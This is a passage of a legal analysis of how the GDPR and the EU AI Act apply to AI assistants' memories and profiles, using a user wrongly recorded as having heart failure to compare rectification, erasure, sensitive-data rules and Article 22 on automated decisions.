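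The steps that led to a conclusion may be checkable even when the conclusion is not. Silva Gomes suggests that people should be able to correct these "intermediate inferences". For example, a prediction of high cancer risk might depend on a habit that the system wrongly attributed to the person. An assistant's note that Ana "should avoid steep climbs" is a judgement, but it depends on a false fact and has no basis without it. To correct the steps, people would need access to them, which *YS* makes uncertain because the Court did not treat legal reasoning about a person as her personal data. The company would also need to keep track of which notes were based on which others.

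### What scholars propose

Häuselmann and Custers hold that the right to rectification in Article 16 covers all personal data, whether collected or inferred. They reject narrower readings, such as the one implied by an Advocate General's opinion in the SCHUFA case, that people could correct the data a credit agency puts into its formula but not the resulting score. The Court did not adopt this limit, and the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines apply rectification to both. Custers had co-written the earlier table that listed "No" for rectification of inferred data, but that table was based mainly on the wording of the provisions, and the later article gives more weight to their purpose.

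Häuselmann and Custers also criticize other scholars' remedies. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would make companies disclose whether their data and methods are accurate and reliable. Häuselmann and Custers expect every company to say they are, because saying otherwise would amount to admitting a breach. They also expect companies to use that statement against anyone who asks for a correction. Jef Ausloos, Michael Veale and René Mahieu would have companies that have good reasons to disagree with a user store both the company's version and the user's. Häuselmann and Custers object that this leaves the inaccurate version in place.

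They propose reversing the burden of proof. A new paragraph in Article 16 would let people contest any personal data that a company has inferred by automated means. The company would then have to stop using the data or correct them as requested, unless it showed that its interests in keeping the contested version prevail.

This would help the user with the supposed fear of failure, who could contest the note without proving anything about her state of mind. Ana would win easily. But the proposed test compares interests and does not directly address whether an inference is true. A company might get to keep a doubtful inference because it had a strong commercial reason, or have to delete a correct one that the user found unflattering because its reason was weak. Häuselmann and Custers expect that companies would have to show why their inferences are accurate, and the new paragraph would achieve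 this more reliably if it required this explicitly.

Silva Gomes recommends that authorities publish guidance on unverifiable and intermediate inferences, and that companies record when their systems draw inferences, which ones can be verified, and how large the error margins are. She does not propose a new right. If a company refuses a correction, it should give its reasons, tell the user where to complain and, as good practice, mark the data as contested. She also encourages companies to accept reasonable requests without full proof when the correction benefits both sides. An assistant's maker usually gains from such a correction, because a wrong note makes its product worse.

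### Ana's remedies compared

| Remedy | What happens to "User has heart failure" | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correction (Art 16) | The company replaces it with a true statement | Ana must know about the note and offer reasonable evidence |
| Supplementary statement (Art 16) | It stays, with Ana's own account beside it | The right exists for incomplete data, and the company's duties are unclear |
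| Restriction (Art 18) | The company keeps it but stops using it while it checks | The effect is temporary |
| Erasure (Art 17) | The company deletes it | Ana needs a legal ground, and the system may infer it again |
| Objection (Art 21) | The company stops using it | The right depends on the company's legal basis |

Correction suits Ana best because it gives the assistant accurate information. The new entry could be "User sometimes cooks low-salt meals for a guest", which would be just as useful for suggesting recipes and reveal much less than the more obvious "User's father has heart failure". That entry would make a lasting record of her father's diagnosis in her account, which he might not want.

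A supplementary statement is more useful for notes that are true but misleading. Silva Gomes gives the example of someone whose file mentions proceedings over a debt but omits that a third party turned out to owe the money. That person can have the file completed. If Ana's note read "User asked about diets for heart failure", she could add that she was asking for her father.

Custers and Vrabec doubt that such statements make much difference, because companies usually store them apart from the data that their software analyses. An assistant could do better than an ordinary database, since a language model can read the statement if the system retrieves it together with the note. But if the note is outright false, the model would receive both the note and a statement contradicting it, and might follow the note.

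The right to restrict processing deserves more attention than it gets. Ana could use it to contest the note because she knows whether she has heart failure. Custers and Vrabec think people can rarely use it this way, since they cannot judge whether inferred data are accurate. The company could comply by excluding the note from what the assistant retrieves, so Ana would get normal walking advice at once, even if checking the note's accuracy took weeks.

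A user can normally erase a saved memory with one click. Ana needs a ground under Article 17 only if the company resists or the claim is in a part of the profile she cannot edit. She could argue that the company processed the data unlawfully by breaching the accuracy principle, or that it does not need a false note. *Nowak* supports the second argument, because the Court linked the erasure of exam scripts to the loss of their value as evidence. Custers and Vrabec suggest that erasure may offer more than rectification when nobody can verify the data, so it would also suit the user with the supposed fear of failure.

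Ana can object to a note without proving it false, but her objection will probably fail if the company's legal basis for the memory is its contract with her. She could still switch the memory off, but she would lose the accurate notes too.

### Why a deleted note can return

If Ana deletes the note but keeps the chat about recipes, the next version of her background profile may repeat the mistake. It might be worded differently, such as "manages a heart condition through diet", and appear under a different heading. Ana would have to find and delete it again.

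Removing the recipe chat might not be enough. While the false note was active, the assistant may have written replies such as "With your heart condition, take the river path", which remain in other chats. A process that reads those chats later could treat the assistant's mistake as evidence about Ana. Other notes may also have been based on the false one, such as a note that she prefers flat walks.

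Custers and Vrabec describe an older version of the problem, in which a municipality deletes data at a resident's request, but a nightly update from a central government database restores it. They say that a company arguably isn't allowed to infer data again after erasing it, although automated tools might keep doing so, and that engineers could design the technology differently.

A company could, for example, keep a short record that Ana rejected the claim about her heart and check each new version of the profile against it. Firms that send advertising similarly keep lists of people who do not want any. Holding a little information about the deleted note to keep it deleted is easier to justify than making Ana repeat her request. The company could also label each note with the messages and earlier notes it came from, so that a correction reached everything that depended on the error. Silva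 Gomes recommends traceable records of this sort for AI systems in general.

The GDPR does not mention deleted data that reappears, but a company's duty to take every reasonable step against inaccuracy continues after it deletes a sentence. If the company knows that its system will read the old chats again, and a simple check would stop the error from coming back, leaving out the check is hard to defend. Correction has an advantage over erasure here because a true sentence left in the profile can steer the next revision. If the false sentence is only erased, nothing in its place leads the system to a different conclusion.

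### Correcting a model

A false statement is much harder to correct if it has entered a model's weights, because nobody can look up a sentence there and change it. The company could fix the training data and retrain the model, train the existing model further, or filter its replies.

As Silva Gomes reports, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wants companies that still have the training data to consider retraining, unless this would disproportionately restrict their freedom to conduct a business. Retraining to correct one false note about a private person almost certainly would. It might also achieve little. Custers and Vrabec think that withdrawing one person's data is unlikely to make much difference to a trained model, and that large groups of people would have to act together to change it. A filter costs less, but it is still unclear whether one can satisfy the accuracy principle.

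If a company uses remembered information for training, the most practical step is to remove Ana's false note from the material before training the next model. If she has the note corrected in time, the error never reaches the model's weights.

### What would settle the dispute

Some of these disagreements could be resolved without new law. A regulator could decide whether a partial summary of a background profile satisfies Article 15, and *F.F.* would be a good reason to decide that it does not. The EDPB could explain in its guidelines whether a person's own account of her tastes and feelings counts as objective evidence.

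Only the Court of Justice can settle whether Article 16 covers inferences that nobody but the user can verify. Ana's case is too easy to test this. A better test would be a claim by a user who disputes a stored statement about her emotions or character and has only her own word as evidence. The Court would then have to choose between requiring objective proof, the standard Häuselmann and Custers find in the case law, and accepting reasonable evidence, as it did in *Deldits*.

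Researchers could test whether deletion works. They could open accounts, mention a relative's illness, and wait for false notes to appear, then delete the notes in some accounts and correct them in others. After the system had revised its profiles several times, they could request full copies of the profiles and count how many errors had come back.

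## Inferences about health, sexuality, politics and belief

"User has heart failure" is a statement about Ana's health, and the GDPR restricts health data more tightly than most other information. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The same rule covers data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data, such as fingerprints, that a company uses to identify someone.

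Whether Article 9 covers false statements affects what Ana has to show. To have the note corrected under Article 16, she has to offer evidence that she is well. But if the note is health data and no exception applies, the company stored it unlawfully, so she can have it erased under Article 17 whether or not she is well.

### The exceptions an assistant could use

For ordinary personal data, the company might rely on its contract with Ana or on its legitimate interests, but Article 9 has no exception for either. The Court of Justice interprets the contract basis strictly even for ordinary data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it required the processing to be "objectively indispensable" to the service and doubted that a social network needed to personalise content. The company cannot keep health data about Ana just because the assistant's memory is useful to her.

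Most of the ten exceptions concern matters such as employment, medical care, legal claims and research. The medical care exception might help a clinic that runs its own assistant, but not the maker of a general-purpose one. That maker could realistically rely on only two exceptions, one for data that the person has "manifestly made public" and one for explicit consent.

The Court interpreted the exception for public data narrowly in *Meta Platforms*. A person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. Typing data into a website is not enough unless the user deliberately chose to let an unlimited number of people see it, so a private chat clearly does not qualify. The exception also applies only to data about the person who published it, so Ana could not make her father's illness public on his behalf. Nor can she have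 published a diagnosis that the assistant invented.

Explicit consent is the more promising route. Under *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the company must first give users an accurate, comprehensive and easily understandable account of what it will do with the data and why. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a company that dominates its market can still obtain valid consent, but it must prove that users consented freely, and its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they did.

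Suppose Ana had agreed that the company could keep notes on her health. She could argue that her consent covered only what she disclosed, not an illness she doesn't have. The company could reply that she had consented to automated note-taking, including its errors. That reply would help the company little, because consent lifts only the prohibition in Article 9, not the duty of accuracy.

### Three judgments on deduction

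Sensitive facts often have to be inferred from other data. The Court first dealt with such inferences under the GDPR in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually known as *OT* after the applicant. Lithuanian law required the heads of establishments that received public funds to declare their private interests. The country's Chief Ethics Commission published most of this information online, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. Readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

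Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or beliefs but data "concerning" health and sex life, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court still treated the two groups alike, partly because the GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health. It held that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data.

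*OT* set no minimum probability, since the data only had to be capable of revealing the information. The Court did not discuss intention, though the Commission was trying to prevent corruption and had no interest in anyone's sexuality. It also did not consider what would follow if readers guessed wrong, for instance because a wife had a name more common among men.

The Court answered some of these questions in *Meta Platforms*. Germany's competition authority had objected in 2019 to the way Facebook's operator collected data about users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. Those sites could include a political party's website or a dating site for gay men. The Court held that this is sensitive processing if it allows sensitive information about the user or anyone else to be revealed, and that a visit can be enough even if the user types nothing. It left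 the question of probability to the German court, which had to determine whether the data "actually allow" the information to be revealed. But it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information.

A visit to a political party's website may show only that someone is curious about the party. The legal news site JD Supra quotes Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court, as doubting that it is relevant, or always possible, to distinguish people interested in a subject from people in the category concerned. Ana was interested in heart failure only because of her father, but her assistant recorded her as a patient.

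*Lindenapotheke* is even closer to her situation. A German pharmacist had been selling medicines on Amazon since 2017, including some non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A competitor went to court to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data. The German Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether an order contained health data, because a customer might be buying for someone else.

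Advocate General Szpunar wanted courts to consider all the circumstances and ask whether the data supported a conclusion about the customer's health with some certainty, according to the law firm HÄRTING's page *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*. He pointed out that people often buy such medicines to keep at home or for others to take.

The Court disagreed with him. It held that the orders were health data even if the customers were the intended users only "with a certain degree of probability". It repeated that neither the accuracy of the information nor the seller's purpose matters. If a customer mentions a family member in the order, the data may reveal that person's health instead. The Court said in its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), that the seller must therefore ask for explicit consent.

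A pharmacy might conclude from an order for allergy tablets that a customer has hay fever when she is buying them for her brother. Ana's note contains the same mistake. On the Court's reasoning, the pharmacy would still be processing health data. The judgment also allows member states to let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR, so a rival company in Germany might be able to sue over notes like Ana's even if no user had complained.

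### Whether a false illness is health data

The best argument against applying Article 9 to Ana's note is that nobody can "reveal" an illness that does not exist, so someone who reads the note learns nothing about her health. On this view, Article 9 protects private facts, while the accuracy principle and the right to rectification deal with falsehoods. Wachter and Mittelstadt criticised a similar position, that the strict rules should apply only to data that reliably reveal a sensitive trait.

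The company could also try to distinguish the judgments from Ana's case. Facebook's operator and the pharmacist held true records of visits and orders, and only a conclusion drawn from them could be wrong, whereas the stored record about Ana is itself false. The Court's remarks about accuracy also appear in its reasoning, not in its formal answers to the German courts.

On the other side, a false statement can do the same harm as a true one. An insurer that believed the note would treat Ana as a heart patient, and a man wrongly recorded as gay may face the same hostility as a gay man. The prohibition would also be unworkable if it covered only true statements. The company can't tell from the note alone whether Ana is ill, so it would have to investigate her health to find out whether it was allowed to store the note. A careless company would also escape the strictest rules because its notes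 were wrong.

The Court came close to deciding the point in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025). An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court held that data about someone's sex life or sexual orientation remain sensitive data despite their "untrue and harmful nature". Because the record itself was false in this case, the company can no longer rely on the distinction between a true record and a false conclusion.

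Some doubt remains about whether *Russmedia* covers Ana's note. The sentence in the judgment mentions only sex life and sexual orientation, and EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that commentators have questioned how far the judgment applies to other situations. The facts also differ, since a malicious person wrote the advertisement for the public to read, whereas software wrote Ana's note and perhaps only the assistant uses it. But the Court relied on the need to define sensitive data broadly, which applies equally to health, and it had already said in *Lindenapotheke*, a case about health data, that accuracy is irrelevant. A court would therefore find it hard to exclude her note, because neither judgment contains a reason why an error by software should count for less than a lie by a person.

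Even if a court excluded it, Article 9 would still apply to the company, because the chat about recipes contains a true statement about her father's heart, and he is probably identifiable through her.

Notes that only hint at an illness are harder to classify. "User prefers flat walks" reveals little about the user's health. But if the same profile also records low-salt cooking and an interest in blood-pressure monitors, a reader could easily deduce a heart condition, and under *OT* that possibility may be enough to make these notes health data. Deleting a note that names the condition would then still leave health data in the profile.

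### If almost every conversation is sensitive

If data count as sensitive whenever someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them, it is difficult to say where the category ends. A man who asks an AI assistant to suggest a restaurant for his anniversary with his husband has disclosed his sexual orientation. Someone who asks for recipes for breaking a fast in the evening has probably disclosed their religion. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a scholarly comment on *Lindenapotheke*, asks what limits, if any, the concept of sensitive data still has.

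Under *Meta Platforms*, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. An assistant's maker receives each message whole and can't know beforehand what it will contain. Read literally, the judgment could make it unlawful to run a general assistant without every user's explicit consent.

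Companies could ask users for that consent, but this would not work for the people users mention. Ana cannot consent for her father, and nobody expects the company to write to him. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court recognised that a medicine order may reveal a relative's health, but it did not explain how the pharmacist should obtain the relative's consent.

Courts could also exclude remote deductions, since the phrases "actually allow" and "a certain degree of probability" leave some room to do so. A request for a vegetarian recipe is weak evidence that someone is Hindu, and a court could reasonably ignore it. But a language model can combine hundreds of such clues over several months, so a threshold based on what a human reader would conclude from one message would miss much of what a profile can contain. If courts instead based the threshold on what software can conclude, they would exclude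 very little.

The Court has ruled twice that Article 9 can apply even if a company did not set out to learn anything sensitive, and a German court has since taken a similar view in a case about a chatbot. *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that a consumer organisation sued the company behind the messaging app Snapchat over its chatbot, My AI. Before first using My AI, people had to tap "Okay" on a notice saying that it could use what they said to personalise their experience, including the advertisements they saw. The Cologne Regional Court barred the company from using these conversations for advertising without a legal basis, and did not accept that sensitive data in a chatbot are only a by-product. *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (de lege data, 2026) concludes from the ruling that Article 9 applies even to data that users volunteer without being asked.

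The objection is much stronger for raw conversations than for memories. A company cannot stop users from mentioning their illnesses, but it does decide which memories to keep. Memories are separate entries, so the company can check them one at a time, and the rule about inseparable data in *Meta Platforms* need not apply. A memory such as "User has heart failure" states a health condition explicitly, so it will be covered wherever the courts eventually set the limit for hints and clues.

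*Russmedia* supports checking for sensitive data in advance. The Court required the marketplace to identify advertisements containing such data before publishing them, and to refuse them if the person concerned had not explicitly consented and no other exception applied. Publishing data online is more dangerous than saving it in a private account, so the duty may not apply in full to AI assistants. But a company that already runs every message through a language model can hardly argue that it is unable to detect the name of a disease.

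### What the makers promise and what they store

OpenAI's earlier policy of storing sensitive facts only on request resembled explicit consent, although Dash and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT fell short of it. A user who writes "Remember that I have diabetes" makes a clear request, although she may not know everything the company will do with the information. Under OpenAI's more recent help page, the user need only have shared the information, which is a much weaker basis for storing it. A user who asks about insulin doses may not want a permanent record of her diabetes. Unless OpenAI obtains explicit consent in some other way, it is hard to see which exception would cover that record. Google's rule that Gemini's memory may use sensitive information from users' chats raises the same problem.

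Anthropic's approach fits Article 9 best, because Claude's memory leaves out health and several other sensitive topics unless the user switches them on. Switching them on could amount to explicit consent if the company properly explained what it would do with the notes. The setting doesn't resolve the status of the conversations themselves, which the company also stores. Dash and colleagues examined only ChatGPT, so their study does not show how reliably Claude leaves these topics out by default.

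These rules would affect invented attributes differently. If an assistant stored health information only on request, it should hardly ever store a false illness, since nobody asks it to remember an illness they don't have. A rule based on what users share offers less protection, because Ana did share a fact about someone's health. A filter by topic fits the Court's approach well, because the filter and Article 9 both apply whether or not a note is true.

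### Emotions and the AI Act

The list in Article 9 is broad but closed, and it does not mention emotions. A note that a user has depression is health data, but a note that he fears failure, like the one Dash and colleagues found, may not be, even if he would mind sharing it much more than his choice of cold remedy. Häuselmann (2024), in *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, calls this "the mental data problem" and thinks lawmakers may have to redraft the list to solve it.

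Since February 2025, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This list does not include health, so the ban would not cover a system that inferred heart failure from someone's voice.

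The Act defines biometric data as data resulting from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. The ban on inferring emotions does not mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses it, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban in the same way. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers a person's mood from the rhythm of their typing, but not from the content of a text.

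Most of what an assistant stores comes from the content of messages. If Ana typed "I'm dreading Monday's meeting" into an assistant at work, and it noted that she was anxious, neither ban would apply. The ban on inferring emotions might apply if she spoke to the assistant and it detected anxiety in her tone of voice. That ban covers only work and education, so a company could analyse her voice at home without breaching it, although it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

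The same inference can therefore fall under different laws depending on the data used to make it. A system that sorted users by religion from their photographs would breach the AI Act even if they consented. If an assistant inferred a user's religion from her questions about fasting, only Article 9 of the GDPR would prohibit it, and her explicit consent could lift that prohibition.

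## Whether the rules on profiling and automated decisions reach an assistant

Ana's assistant concluded from her messages that she has heart failure, and a month later it used that to choose a flat riverside walk for her. The GDPR's rules on profiling apply to both steps, however small the consequences. Article 22, on automated decisions, applies only when the outcome significantly affects the person. The choice of a walk almost certainly doesn't qualify, but some other uses of a profile might.

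### When an assistant profiles its user

The note about Ana meets each part of the GDPR's definition of profiling. Software wrote it, using her messages to draw a conclusion about her health. The conclusion is false, but the definition does not require a profile to be correct.

Some stored facts probably fall outside the definition of profiling. According to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a business that sorts its customers by age or sex to get an overview of them, without predicting anything, is not necessarily profiling them. An assistant does something similar when it saves a wedding anniversary at the user's request. A background profile is a much clearer case, since the system compiles it from past chats to work out what will suit the user. Many saved memories qualify too, because they record personal preferences, which the definition lists.

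The GDPR allows profiling, but the company must tell users that it profiles them and what the consequences are. It also needs a legal basis. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) relies on the contract with the user for following her custom instructions, and on legitimate interests for suggesting topics she may like. ChatGPT writes most of its memories unprompted, so they resemble suggestions more than instructions. If legitimate interests are also the basis for those memories, a user can object to them.

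Advertising needs its own legal basis. For personalised ads, OpenAI relies on consent, which also lets it use a record of the ads a person has viewed and information from advertisers, such as what the person has bought from them. For generic ads, which depend mainly on the current chat, it relies on legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that this is OpenAI's own account of its legal position, not a finding by a regulator or court.

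A company can't obtain consent by ticking the box for the user. Föhlisch's *LG Köln* reports that the Cologne Regional Court confirmed this in its judgment of 17 September 2026 on Snapchat's chatbot. According to Pfitzer, the consumer organisation that sued had also challenged advertising topics that the company had preselected in minors' accounts.

### The right to refuse marketing

A user has an absolute right under Article 21 to object to direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose. The company must tell her about this right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with her.

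Suppose the company used the note about Ana's heart to show her advertisements for blood pressure monitors. She could make it stop doing so without proving that she is well, or even saying what bothers her. But the note would stay in her account and continue to affect her walks.

If personalised ads depend on consent, a user can withdraw it, so the right to object matters more for generic ads. It's unclear whether the right covers them, because the GDPR doesn't define direct marketing. ChatGPT's ad system picks an ad for one person from what she has just typed, which looks a lot like marketing to an individual. A company could still compare a generic ad in a chat to an ad for saucepans beside a newspaper recipe, which every reader sees. If a court decided that the chat ad was direct marketing, OpenAI would have to stop using her chat to choose ads, although it could still show her an ad that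 didn't depend on her data.

OpenAI lets free users remove ads if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. That option can't replace the right to object, because Article 12 requires companies to act on objections free of charge.

A false note can also affect ads indirectly, through the assistant's replies. When personalised ads are on, OpenAI counts "personalized model responses" in the current chat among the signals it may use. If the assistant wrote "With your heart condition, take the river path", the ad system could pick up the supposed illness from the reply. OpenAI's rule against placing ads near conversations about personal health should block an ad beside that reply, but it might not block one beside a reply that recommended gentle exercise without mentioning the condition.

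On 1 October 2026, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), publicly warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. In August, OpenAI had announced ads in 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). The warning does not oblige any company to change its product, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission remains OpenAI's lead authority. The warning is most useful to people who have not yet decided whether to consent.

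### What Article 22 requires

TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* sets out the three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The leading judgment on the term is the Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer who had been refused credit because of such a score asked for the logic behind it and for the erasure of data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

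The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments for this conclusion. The first is that, as the German court described the facts, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second is that people who face an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could hardly have done so because it had not calculated it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern about a "lacuna in legal protection" in such arrangements.

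Article 22 therefore binds the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this means it applies even if nobody invokes it.

Ana might argue that her note works like a credit score, since the assistant relies on it whenever she asks about walks. But *SCHUFA* gives her little help if she is the only person who relies on the assistant's conclusion, because the score in that case went to a third party, and the GDPR's definition of a third party excludes the data subject. She would then have to show that the recommendation is itself a decision. The Court's broad reading of "decision" makes that possible, and recital 71 says that a decision may include a "measure".

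It is usually easier to establish whether the processing is solely automated. The Article 29 Working Party says that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider the relevant data. Nobody at the company reviews the assistant's choice of a walk. Ana's freedom to ignore the advice makes its effect on her less serious, but it doesn't count as human involvement under Article 22.

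A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a "similarly significant" effect. The Working Party asks whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

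When all three conditions apply, the company may make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Legitimate interests are not enough. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The limits are tighter for decisions that use special category data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. If an insurer's software rejected Ana because of her supposed heart failure, the insurer could not rely on contractual necessity alone.

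### What the company must explain

The Court considered explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, resisted giving her a full explanation, citing trade secrecy.

The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

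It also stopped companies from deciding for themselves whether a trade secret justifies withholding information. A company that makes this claim must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in that case. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

A language model has no formula with a fixed weight for each fact about the user, so its maker can't explain a reply the way a credit agency might explain a score. But the company could still make the comparison the Court suggested. The model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the company would ask it Ana's question about hills several times with the note and several times without. If the hill routes reappeared whenever the note was absent, the note would explain the advice.

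Ana can be sure of getting such an explanation only if Article 22 applies. Article 15 grants information about the logic of automated decisions "at least in those cases", so it is unclear whether this right covers other profiling. The Court's procedure for trade secrets should be useful in other cases too, because a regulator would face the same conflict between access and secrecy if a company withheld part of a background profile.

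OpenAI's European policy lists users' rights to access, delete, correct, move and restrict their data, and to object to its use. The list doesn't mention automated decisions. OpenAI would have to tell users if ChatGPT made decisions covered by Article 22, so it presumably takes the view that ChatGPT makes none.

### Where four uses of a profile fall

The threshold depends so much on consequences that the same kind of use can fall on either side of it.

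| Use of the profile | Probably below the threshold | Probably above it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone or recommendation | The assistant suggests a river path | A clinic's assistant refuses someone an appointment |
| Restriction of an adult as a suspected minor | Some content is unavailable until a quick age check | The adult loses a paid account she needs for work |
| Price, offer or advertisement | An ad for cookware | An insurance quote so high that it shuts the person out |
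| Inference that reaches someone else | A manager reads it and weighs it with other evidence | An insurer rejects nearly everyone with a certain score |

#### Tone and recommendations

An assistant that writes more gently because it has recorded a user's fear of failure does not affect her rights, and the change seems unlikely to matter as much as a refused loan. Ana's walks are a slightly stronger case because the advice affects what she does. She can still choose a hilly walk, but she doesn't know that the assistant left those walks out because of an illness she doesn't have.

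Medical advice would be harder to dismiss, because the result could be serious if the false note led the assistant to warn Ana against a treatment she needed. The Working Party's test includes effects on a person's choices, so it could cover such advice. The company would reply that it only provided information and Ana made the decision. That reply is weaker if the assistant itself acts, for example by cancelling her booking for a mountain tour.

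#### An adult whom the system takes for a minor

An age estimate differs from advice because the company acts on it whether or not the user agrees. OpenAI uses such estimates to provide an "age-appropriate experience" and to keep ads away from minors. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor may therefore lose access to some content, though she also sees no ads.

Some mistakes are inevitable, since the system applies general patterns to individuals. Custers and Vrabec give the example of John, a teenager who is assigned a 55% probability of being a gamer because 55% of teenagers are, though he may never have played a game. Similarly, an adult who uses ChatGPT at hours typical of teenagers could be mistaken for one.

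The restriction is clearly a decision, and unless an employee reviews it, it is solely automated. The dispute would be over whether its effect is significant enough. A filter on violent stories that the user can lift the same day is a nuisance. She has a much better argument if she can't prove her age, or if the filter blocks the subject of her novel for months, particularly if she pays for the service. She may also have to give the company or its contractor identity information to correct a wrong guess about her age.

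If the restriction did meet the threshold, OpenAI's legal basis might not be sufficient. For age estimation, OpenAI cites legal obligations or, where it has no specific obligation, legitimate interests. A legal obligation could satisfy Article 22 if the law authorised automated restrictions and contained suitable safeguards, but legitimate interests could not.

#### Prices, offers and advertisements

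The Working Party thinks targeted advertising usually has no significant effect. Its example is an ad for a mainstream fashion shop that reaches women of a certain age in the Brussels region. The effect can be significant if the profiling is intrusive or the advertiser exploits a weakness. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans may take out a loan and fall further into debt.

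An assistant may hold unusually detailed information about such difficulties, because people ask it how to deal with debts or stop gambling. OpenAI's rule on sensitive topics governs where an ad appears, which is a separate question from whether a memory of a user's debts could help select an ad beside a later, harmless chat. For most users, the right to refuse marketing is the better remedy, because they don't have to show any effect to use it.

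A personalised price that adds a few euros to a train ticket would not meet the threshold, but the Working Party says a price can meet it if it is high enough to bar someone from a product or service. Consumer law offers some protection below the threshold by requiring online traders to disclose that they have personalised a price by automated means, whatever the amount.

#### Employers, insurers and lenders

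*SCHUFA* is most relevant when an assistant's inference is passed to someone else. If an assistant's maker sold insurers an estimate of each user's health, and the insurers nearly always followed it, the maker would be in the credit agency's position and could not defend itself by saying that the insurers made the final decision.

OpenAI's European policy does not list insurers or lenders among the recipients of users' data. Employers are a more realistic concern, since the administrators of a business account may be able to read what its users type. If Ana had asked for the recipes through her employer's account, a manager might see the chat and wrongly assume that she was ill. But a manager who considered this along with other evidence before refusing her a promotion would be making a human decision, so Ana would have to rely on employment law and the rules about health data instead of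 Article 22.

Inferences can also reach third parties through tracking software on an assistant's website. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) describes a study in which the IMDEA Networks Institute examined nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In three of the nine web versions, automatically generated summaries of chats reached third parties. The trackers the researchers identified included ones from Google, Meta and TikTok. A summary such as "Low-salt diet for heart failure" doesn't identify the patient, so a company that receives it could repeat an assistant's mistake of assuming that the patient is the user.

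The study is evidence that such data are passed on, but not that lenders or insurers use them. If a data broker turned the summaries into a score that lenders relied on heavily, *SCHUFA* would make the broker responsible under Article 22. Under the ordinary rules, the assistant's maker would still have to justify sending the summaries.

### Small effects over many months

Ana may ask the assistant to suggest a walk every weekend. No single gentle route matters much, but after a year of them she may be less fit and may have begun to think of herself as someone who should avoid hills. Article 22 refers to "a decision", which seems to require a court to look at each recommendation separately. She would then lose every time, because no single recommendation affects her enough.

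She could instead argue that the relevant decision was the one to store the note. *SCHUFA* offers some support, because the Court looked past the final refusal to the earlier step that had largely determined it. The Working Party's reference to prolonged effects also helps. But in *SCHUFA* a separate company took the earlier step, whereas here both steps occur within one company's software. Ana would also struggle to prove her loss, because she would need to know which routes the assistant would have suggested without the note and whether she would have taken them.

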